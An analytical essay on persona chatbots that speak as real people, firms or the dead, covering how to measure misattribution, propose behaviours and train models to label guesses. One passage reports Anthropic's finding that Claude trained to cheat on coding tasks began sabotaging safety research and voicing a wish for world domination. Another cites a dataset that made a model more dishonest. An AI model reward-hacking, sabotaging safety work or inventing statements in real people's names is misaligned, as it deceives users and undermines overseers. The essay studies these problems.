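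An imitation test can help an operator who wants a convincing character, and it can show how easily a chatbot could deceive a person's friends. But a chatbot that passes the test and often misattributes statements is worse than an unconvincing one that misattributes them equally often, because fewer people will doubt it. Even experts on Daniel Dennett's work often mistook a machine's answers for his.

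### Checking guesses against later statements

Labeled guesses don't count as misattributions, but users will still want to know how accurate they are. Testers can compare the guesses with what the person says later. Suppose Ask Dr. Lind made 60 labeled guesses in June, and by December Dr. Lind has spoken about 20 of those subjects. If 14 of the 20 guesses match what she said, the chatbot was right 70 percent of the time, with an interval of about 48 to 85 percent. Testers who don't want to wait can choose an earlier year, give the chatbot only what she had said by then, and check its guesses against her later statements, much as Li and colleagues did in InterviewSim.

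The language model must not have been trained on the later statements, or the chatbot could be repeating them rather than predicting them. Such training is hard to rule out with a recent model and a famous person. People may also choose to discuss the subjects on which their opinions are easiest to guess. And the testers shouldn't revise the misattribution rate downward when an unlabeled claim turns out to be right.

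Living experts can also grade a chatbot. Dr. Lind should answer the questions before she reads the chatbot's replies, so that they don't influence her. She could then mark whether each reply matches what she thinks and, separately, whether she has ever said it in public. A reply that matches a view she has never expressed publicly is a good guess but not a supported claim. She should answer some of the questions again a few weeks later. If her two sets of answers agree only 85 percent of the time, nobody should expect the chatbot's answers to match hers 95 percent of the time.

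Organizations can do the same, but their graders should know what the organization has formally adopted. Two graders should work separately, because a sales manager and a lawyer may read the refund policy differently. Graders may also have a reason to be unfair. A company might disown an accurate but expensive statement of its policy, and a politician might approve a flattering invention. The testers can check for this by mixing in genuine past statements and seeing whether the graders recognize them.

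Neither method can establish what a dead person would have said about something new, because the dead make no later statements and can't grade the chatbot's answers. If relatives grade them instead, they measure how well the chatbot matches their own picture of the person. Testers can still hold back a scholar's last ten years of writing and see how well a chatbot predicts it from the earlier work. A good result would give some reason to trust its guesses about similar questions from the same period, but much less reason to trust its guess about a law passed twenty years after the scholar died. The misattribution rate itself is just as easy to measure for the dead as for the living, because it depends only on the record.

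### Estimating the rate in real use

Real users may ask different questions from the ones testers choose. In the worked example, 30 percent of the claims came from questions with no answer in the record. Suppose that in real use 90 percent of the claims come from questions the record answers, 8 percent from questions it doesn't and 2 percent from questions with a false premise. If the chatbot does as well on each kind as it did in the test, its misattribution rate would be about 10 percent instead of 20. Users' questions may also be vaguer than the testers', or come at the end of a long conversation, so it is better to look at real conversations.

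An operator can measure the rate by drawing conversations at random from its logs and labeling the claims as before. It shouldn't rely on user complaints, because people rarely complain about an invention they haven't noticed. Labelers also have to judge whether the user was asking sincerely. If a user asked "Dr. Lind" to plan a banquet for vampires, her recipes aren't misattributions. Some conversations will be unclear, and the operator can calculate the rate both with and without them.

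A simple random sample may include too few serious cases. Suppose the site has 50,000 conversations a month, and 1,000 of them are about medication. A random sample of 400 would include only about eight medication conversations. The operator could instead draw 200 from the medication conversations and 200 from the rest. If it finds a misattribution in 60 of the first group and 10 of the second, the rates are 30 and 5 percent. The overall rate must weight each group by its share of all conversations, so it is 2 percent of 30 plus 98 percent of 5, or 5.5 percent. Dividing 70 by 400 would give 17.5 percent, more than three times the correct figure.

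Sampling users' conversations raises privacy problems, particularly with griefbots, whose users may talk about things they have told nobody else. Operators can ask for permission and remove names before anyone reads the conversations, but people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Outsiders also depend on operators to share the logs or let an auditor draw the sample. Chatbots that people run on their own computers may have no central logs, so researchers would have to ask volunteers to donate conversations.

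### Harms that the rate doesn't count

A rate counts every misattribution equally, whether Ask Dr. Lind gets the year of her doctorate wrong or tells a diabetic, in her name, to stop taking insulin. A chatbot with a rate of 2 percent could therefore be more dangerous than one with a rate of 10 percent. Testers can have people grade the misattributions by how much harm they could do, and publish the worst ones in full. The number of people who hear a claim matters too. Even a rate of zero wouldn't excuse using Dr. Lind's name without her consent.

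An average error rate can also hide higher rates for some people. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models who had written short quotations, without letting them look anything up. The best models were right only about a quarter of the time. Although the researchers had matched the authors for fame, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about 10 percentage points more accurate for white men than for any other group. When the researchers asked about a quotation's context instead of its author, GPT-5.1 named nobody for 47 percent of quotations by white men and 64 percent of those by Black women. A persona chatbot does the reverse, producing words for a given person, but a company that offers hundreds of expert personas should still check whether its errors fall mainly on certain groups.

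Omissions are harder to measure because somebody has to decide what the chatbot should have said. A misattribution rate doesn't count them, so a simulated Henry Ford that mentions only his apology for antisemitism would have a rate of zero. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 benchmarks for misleading output from language models. All of them tested for fabrication, nine tested for omission, and only three touched on statements that are true but misleading.

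Testers can catch some of this by listing, before they see the replies, the facts an honest answer to each question must include. Ortu and colleagues had judges grade the less factual answers on a four-point scale, with separate grades for answers that leave out or soften the worst facts and for answers that present a false account as equally valid. A historian could grade the simulated Ford's replies similarly, although two historians might well disagree about what the replies should include.

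## What behaviour should be trained, and how?

A developer who learns that a chatbot misattributes 20 percent of its claims has to decide what the chatbot should do instead. It could refuse to speak as real people and organizations, or discuss them only in the third person. It could speak as them but tie each claim to the record and label its guesses. Or it could stay fully in character until the user asks a sincere question or faces a serious decision.

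### Four candidate behaviors

Refusing to speak as any real person or organization is the easiest behavior to specify and test. A model that always refuses can't make up statements in their name, and it doesn't have to judge whether an operator has permission. Strangers couldn't have used such a model to imitate Jennifer Crecente. But Air Canada needs its chatbot to speak for the company, and Mark Sewards wanted one that spoke as him. A blanket refusal would also stop a student from arguing with a simulated Hobbes, and anyone determined to imitate a colleague could switch to a downloaded model.

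Speaking only in the third person suits an unauthorized chatbot about a scholar's work, because it can naturally say "she might have opposed it" and needs no permission to explain her books. It improves accuracy less than one might hope. The models that Peters and colleagues asked about German and Dutch parties already spoke in the third person, and they still did worse when the relevant passage was missing. Jake Moffatt would have lost the same money if Air Canada's chatbot had written "Air Canada allows" instead of "we allow". The third person would also spoil the experience for a child who wants to interview Darwin.

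A chatbot that speaks in the first person but sticks to the record lets users interview the person or organization it represents without losing much accuracy. This approach works well for a company's help desk or for a simulated Daniel Dennett explaining his own books. It fails for a novelist who wants Darwin and Marx to quarrel over dinner, since the two never met and nearly every line would need to be labelled as invented. It also fails when there is hardly any record, as with a griefbot built from one paragraph about a grandfather.

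Staying in character until something serious comes up is the best behaviour for fiction, games and classroom debates. But it relies on the user to ask a sincere question, and they may not think to ask until after the harm is done. S17, the woman whose simulated grandmother "remembered" a scarf on a windy day, had not asked one before the chatbot gave her a false memory. A pupil who hears a simulated Himmler express remorse may believe the real Himmler felt it.

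### A procedure for choosing

Each behaviour fails in some case, so a model needs a way to choose among them. The procedure below is a proposal, and no company appears to have adopted it.

The model should first judge whether the user expects the truth. Someone who types "write a scene where Darwin insults Marx" doesn't, so the model can invent freely. Someone who opens a website with Dr. Lind's name at the top probably does. When the model can't tell, it should assume the user expects the truth and label anything it invents. Leaving out a needed label could lead a student to choose the wrong university, which is worse than spoiling a joke with an unnecessary one.

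Authorization then determines whether the model can speak in the first person. If the party runs the chatbot or has agreed to it, the model can speak as the party. If a living expert hasn't agreed, the model should explain her published work in the third person. It can speak as a long-dead public figure for teaching, or as a woman's late grandmother if the woman set up the chatbot for her own use. If a stranger wants a public chatbot of a private person, the model should decline. The model usually can't verify authorization, so it has to rely on what the operator states unless something in the conversation contradicts it. The rest of the procedure applies equally to authorized chatbots.

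The model's response then depends on how far the record settles the question and how high the stakes are. The stakes are high when the user may spend money, change a treatment, cast a vote, give evidence or revise a memory of someone they loved.

| The record | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Settles the question | State the answer in the party's voice. | State it, with its source and date. |
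| Bears on the question without settling it | Give a labeled guess. | Report what the record contains, mark anything further as a guess, and name someone who can answer. |
| Contains nothing relevant | Decline in character, or give a labeled guess. | Say that there is no known answer, and don't guess in the party's name. |
| Contains conflicting statements | Describe the conflict. | Describe it with dates, and don't choose a side. |

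A few requirements should apply in every case, including in a story once the user sincerely steps outside it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) or Anthropic's constitution already includes some of them.

| What should always hold | Present status |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. | An existing Anthropic rule that operators can't override |
| It doesn't offer an invented quotation as real. | Covered by both companies' honesty rules, though a developer can explicitly override OpenAI's; making it impossible to override is a proposal |
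| It tells a sincere asker whether the party really said something, or admits that it doesn't know. | Proposal |
| It doesn't promise money or action unless the party has given it the power to. | Proposal |
| It doesn't claim a license or an endorsement that doesn't exist. | Law in some US states for certain health licenses; otherwise a proposal |

### An airline, an economist and a mother

Suppose a customer asks an airline's chatbot to waive her flight-change fee because her father is in the hospital. A friend has told her that the airline always does this, but its published rules don't mention it.

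A poor answer would be "Yes, we waive the fee for family emergencies. Go ahead and rebook, and we'll credit you." The friend may be right about what agents do, but the chatbot has no information about it and can't issue the credit. "We don't make exceptions" would also be invented. The chatbot could say: "I'm sorry about your father. Our published fee to change this ticket is $75, and the rules don't mention family emergencies. An agent may be able to waive the fee, but I can't, and I don't know whether we'd refund it afterward. I'd suggest speaking to one before you rebook. Shall I connect you?"

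The chatbot can say "we" because the airline runs it. The most useful part of the answer is the advice about when to ask for the discount, since Moffatt's trouble came from paying first and asking later. If the airline has an unwritten practice, it could write it down and give it to the chatbot.

In the next example, a living economist named Nora Velde has authorized a persona built from her columns. A user asks it what she thinks of yesterday's budget, which cut the fuel tax. The persona should first search for anything she has published since then, because a real comment is better than a guess, but in this case the search finds nothing.

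Suppose a chatbot speaking as Nora Velde is asked about the fuel tax cut in yesterday's budget. A good answer is: "I can't find anything I've published on yesterday's budget. In a March column I argued that cutting fuel tax mostly helps people who drive a lot, and that buses were a better use of the money. That might suggest I'd oppose this cut, but this is the chatbot's guess, and Nora Velde may see it differently once she has read the details." A more tempting answer is "I'm dismayed. As I've argued for years, this is a handout to drivers." It sounds like her and may even be right, but she hasn't said it, and a journalist could publish it as a quote within hours.

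The answer changes from "I" to her name where it goes beyond her recorded views. This is slightly clumsy, but it makes the label hard to miss. The guess could easily be wrong, for instance if the same budget doubled spending on buses. If the user asks for a quotation to publish, the persona should offer a sentence from the March column, with its date, and nothing newer.

In the last conversation, a woman is talking to a griefbot of her mother that she built from old messages and photographs. She and her mother argued in April, and her mother died in June before they had properly made up. The woman types, "Did you forgive me?"

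Suppose a woman asks a chatbot that speaks as her dead mother whether her mother forgave her after an argument. "Of course I did, sweetheart. I forgave you that same night" is kind, but it tells her something false about the most painful part of her life. "As an AI language model, I cannot forgive" avoids the falsehood but is cruel. The chatbot could instead use what she has given it: "I'm an AI, so I can't tell you whether she forgave you, and I don't want to make that up. But you showed me the card she sent in May, after the argument. She signed it 'all my love' and asked when you were coming home. Do you want to tell me about the argument?" This reply offers her something her mother really wrote, without claiming that it proves forgiveness.

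This answer may comfort her less than the invented one. One of the women Li and Lan interviewed felt relief when her simulated grandmother seemed to forgive her, even though she knew it wasn't real. If a user says beforehand that she wants to hear the words and knows they will be made up, the chatbot can say them, because she has set up a performance. Otherwise, "did you forgive me?" looks like a sincere question. A model will sometimes misjudge this, and some mourners will get a careful answer when they wanted an invented one.

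### From written rules to example dialogues

Developers usually write rules first, then train the model on example conversations, then on comparisons between replies, and then with rewards. The rules matter because everyone who writes examples or grades replies works from them. They should include hard cases, such as the three above, where reasonable people might disagree. Developers also have to test whether the training worked. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow its rules. Similar tests for persona chatbots could measure the misattribution rate.

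Example dialogues show the model how to follow the rules. *RoleMRC* (2025), a collection of role-play training data, has one set of scripted replies for questions that the supplied passages don't answer and another for questions beyond the character's knowledge. The distinction is useful because a user learns different things from "my columns don't cover this" and "I know nothing about economics". But the scripts are stiff. Van Gogh wouldn't decline by saying "Sorry, I cannot provide a direct answer to this question", so a developer would want examples in many voices.

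The examples should also come in pairs. In one, a user writing a play asks "Darwin" whether he ever met Marx and gets a lively invented anecdote. In the other, a museum visitor asks the same question and gets the truth. If every example with a famous name ends in a caveat, the model will probably learn to add one whenever a famous name appears.

Anthropic's work suggests a reason to include an explicit request for the performance in such examples. In its account, training also teaches a model what sort of character its assistant is. When the company trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, Claude also began sabotaging safety research and expressing a desire for world domination. When the training prompts explicitly asked it to cheat, the desire for world domination went away. Anthropic compares this to the difference between learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.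 By the same reasoning, examples in which a model speaks confidently as a real doctor might teach it that its assistant is someone who makes false claims, if they contain no request for a performance. Nobody has shown this for personas, but adding the request takes almost no effort.

The training method matters too. Sturgeon and colleagues' more thorough character training made a model defend historical errors much more often than ordinary fine-tuning did. This is a problem for a model playing Darwin, which has to step out of the role when asked.

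### What raters prefer

In a preference comparison, a rater sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write replies like the one chosen. The rater may be a person or another model, and people and models can disagree about personas. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), a user writes, "Hello there Obi One Kenobi". In one reply, the model answers as the Jedi master. In the other, it explains that it is an AI and offers to help. Six of seven human raters preferred the reply in character, and the seventh chose neither. Of 21 language models acting as raters, 12 preferred the reply in which the model said it was an AI.

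This is only one example, but those 12 models would teach a chatbot to interrupt harmless fun. Human raters could make the opposite mistake when the persona is a real economist. If they see two answers about the budget and nothing else, they will probably find the confident one more helpful and more like her, because they can't know that she never said it. Raters therefore need to see the relevant part of the record and a note on whether the user expects the truth.

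Training on comparisons can go badly without this, as an experiment on ordinary factual questions shows. In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested several training methods on a small reasoning model, using 300 difficult questions. Before training, the model answered 78 percent wrongly and declined 20 percent. After it was trained to prefer a stronger model's answers to its own, it answered 88 percent wrongly and declined only 8 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning also raised the share of wrong answers, to 83 percent, although right answers rose too, from about 2 to 8 percent. In both cases the model seems to have learned to answer confidently more than it learned the facts.

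### Rewards for declining

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to the same question, a grader scores each one, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Whether the model learns to decline depends on how the grader scores declining compared with guessing.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and declining to answer earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, guessing earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, points on average, so it is better than declining only when p is above one half.

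| Right answer | Declining | Wrong answer | Answering pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| +1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| +2 | +1 | −1 | 2/3 |

With the scores in the top row, declining is no better than being wrong, so the model should always guess. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that a model almost stopped declining when the reward scored declining and answering wrongly the same. When declining earned a neutral score and a wrong answer a negative one, the model kept declining a meaningful share of questions.

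Ren and colleagues trained a model with the scores in the bottom row and a reward for reasoning that agreed with a reference source. Wrong answers fell from 78 to 58 percent, and refusals doubled to 41 percent. The share of right answers stayed at about 1.7 percent, so the model made fewer things up but learned nothing new about the subjects.

Persona training can improve on this because the developer can check in advance whether the record answers each training question. The grader can then reward declining only when the record lacks the answer, so a model earns nothing by declining questions it should have answered. Suppose a supported answer earns 1 point, an invented one loses 1, and declining earns 1 if the record lacks the answer and 0 if it has it. Suppose also that the record has the answer with probability q, and that the model answers correctly whenever the record has it. Answering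 then earns 2q − 1 on average and declining earns 1 − q, so answering scores higher when q is above two thirds.

The same arithmetic can account for stakes. If an invented medical opinion loses 4 points instead of 1, answering is worthwhile only when q is above five sixths. Labeled guesses need their own score, and the grader should accept the label only where the record leaves the question open. Otherwise the model could learn to write "my guess is" in front of everything, including facts it could have looked up.

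### Does this work for characters?

Using their CHARM test, Han and colleagues found that models often answer questions they know their character couldn't. They suggest training that penalizes such answers, but leave it to future work. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) have already tried something close to it in *MOA*, training an 8-billion-parameter model with separate rewards for basic conversation, staying within the character's knowledge, and style. One of their tests checks whether a model answers when its character could know the answer and refuses when it couldn't. On this test, the model scored 0.49 out of 1 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.67 after their training. GPT-4o scored 0.46.

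They also tried each reward alone, using a simpler version of the method. Rewarding knowledge raised the score to 0.71, but rewarding style lowered it slightly to 0.46. A developer who rewards only a convincing voice therefore shouldn't expect the model to also become more honest about the limits of the character's knowledge.

Liao and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to mark a reply down if the persona confidently answers a question about something its description doesn't mention. Training should discourage this too. They also reserved the top score for replies that don't acknowledge being an AI. That makes sense for an invented teenager in a test, but a developer who used these instructions to train a simulated doctor would be rewarding it for hiding that it is an AI from a patient who sincerely asks.

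*CRPO* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) improved two small models with only 650 training examples, and reports fewer hallucinations and more consistent characters. The method adds a reply written without the character to each group of replies, as an example of what to avoid. This stops the character from fading into a generic assistant, but it might also discourage the model from stepping out of the role when it should. *Character-R1* (2026), an earlier method that *CRPO* builds on, uses rewards that a program can check, and reports its largest gains in knowledge, persona and memory.

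These results make it likely that developers can train models to decline questions while staying in character. They don't show that the same training stops a model from inventing a living economist's opinion of a budget. It is harder to grade whether an opinion is invented than whether a medieval knight would have heard of telephones.

Training can also have unintended effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a business-skills dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and earlier work in which outdated bird names made a model behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Ye and colleagues built 6,575 more datasets of this kind. Machine-learning researchers who read a selection predicted the effect correctly 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Ye and colleagues had searched for data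 with surprising effects, so ordinary persona training is probably safer than this result suggests. Still, a developer should check whether a model that has learned to decline as Nora Velde now also declines ordinary questions about tax.

### Can retrieval and filtering do it instead?

Most operators can't retrain a model, but they can change its prompt. Bai and colleagues added each dead character's year of death to the prompt and told the model to compare it with the date of the event in question. The share of questions about events after the character's death that Llama declined rose by 75.5 percentage points. But the model also became worse at dates, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer fell by 6.5 points compared with ordinary role-play.

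It worked better to decide outside the model what a character can know. In Zhang's tests, eleven open models used information hidden from their characters 60.7 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. When the input described only what the character could observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away", this excess fell to zero, and the characters still used permitted information as often as before. Models were much less reliable when asked to filter the scene themselves, because they also removed permitted information. In one comparison, characters' use of private messages they were allowed to read fell by 41 points.

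An operator could do something similar for Dr. Lind by having a separate program check whether her publications address a question before the chatbot answers. But this check can't remove what the model learned in training. Han and colleagues found that when GPT-5.5 recognized a limit but gave the correct answer anyway, it almost always had the fact stored in its parameters. A model's default opinions about diets would also be stored there, however carefully the input was filtered.

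The quality of the documents matters as much as the search. In *Cognitively-Inspired Episodic Memory Architectures for Accurate and Efficient Character AI*, Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola (2025) built a simulated Vincent van Gogh from a long biography and 863 letters to and from him. A language model rewrote these texts as 1,774 first-person memories, and the chatbot retrieved about three of them for each question. With GPT-4, retrieved passages supported 73 percent of the claims in its replies, compared with 58 percent for a system that searched the original texts. When GPT-4 compared the two systems' answers to 33 questions, each system won six and they tied on the other 21.

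The first of those results measures agreement with the rewritten memories, so it is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds. In one example, the source text reports that van Gogh's brother Theo urged him to paint more slowly. In the rewritten memory, van Gogh asks, "But how can I deny the fervor that fuels my existence?" If the chatbot repeated that line, it would count as supported, although a language model wrote it. More than half of the memories come from the biography, so they present a biographer's account as van Gogh's own words.

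Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola acknowledge that they didn't systematically check the facts or test the chatbot on users. When they asked it about one date on which nothing notable happened, it replied that it had no specific memory instead of inventing one. Their system searches short summaries and then gives the model a longer text. It could still search the summaries but give the model the original letter, which would make real quotation possible but might make the replies less lively.

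### Won't constant caveats ruin fiction and teaching?

Disclaimers would interrupt a performance that the user has set up, so the procedure doesn't require them there. The Obi-Wan case suggests that people notice and dislike needless disclaimers. Developers should therefore measure needless interruptions as well as misattributions, for example by counting how often a model breaks character in stories where nobody asked it to.

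In teaching, a label can be part of the lesson. A philosophy teacher wants students to know which claims Hobbes made and which ones follow from what he wrote. A model speaking as Hobbes can mark that difference in character by saying, "I never wrote about vaccines, but you could try my argument about the sovereign." The label doesn't have to mention AI or sound like a legal notice.

The objection is stronger when most of a conversation goes beyond the record. A museum visitor who asks a model speaking as van Gogh twenty questions his letters don't answer would hear twenty labels and probably stop listening to them. A single announcement at the start would be less tiring, but easier to forget. A museum that wants the model to discuss everything as van Gogh will have to accept some tedium or some invented answers.

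### Can't operators simply turn it off?

OpenAI's rules often allow these protections to be overridden. Making more of them impossible to override would also restrict harmless uses. As OpenAI points out, a model running inside another company's product can't know whether there is a separate user at all. To the model, a novelist generating dialogue through a program may look exactly like a website that deceives its visitors, so a strict ban on invented opinions would block both.

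A narrower rule avoids most of that problem. The model could follow an instruction to play Dr. Lind with full confidence, but answer truthfully when someone in the conversation sincerely asks whether she really said something. Anthropic already has a similar rule for when someone sincerely asks whether they are talking to an AI. The novelist would rarely trigger the narrower rule, but it wouldn't help a reader who never thinks to ask.

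A button beside each reply could let users see the passage the reply relies on, or tell them that there isn't one. The button would be separate from the role-play, so a mourner could ignore it, and the model wouldn't have to work out whether a question was sincere. The operator also has to provide whatever the chatbot offers, such as an agent who can waive a fee.

Training what a model says won't solve every problem. A model can't pay Nora Velde or shut down a griefbot when a brother objects, so companies need people who can. Courts and legislatures have to decide who may use a name and who pays when a customer relies on a false promise.
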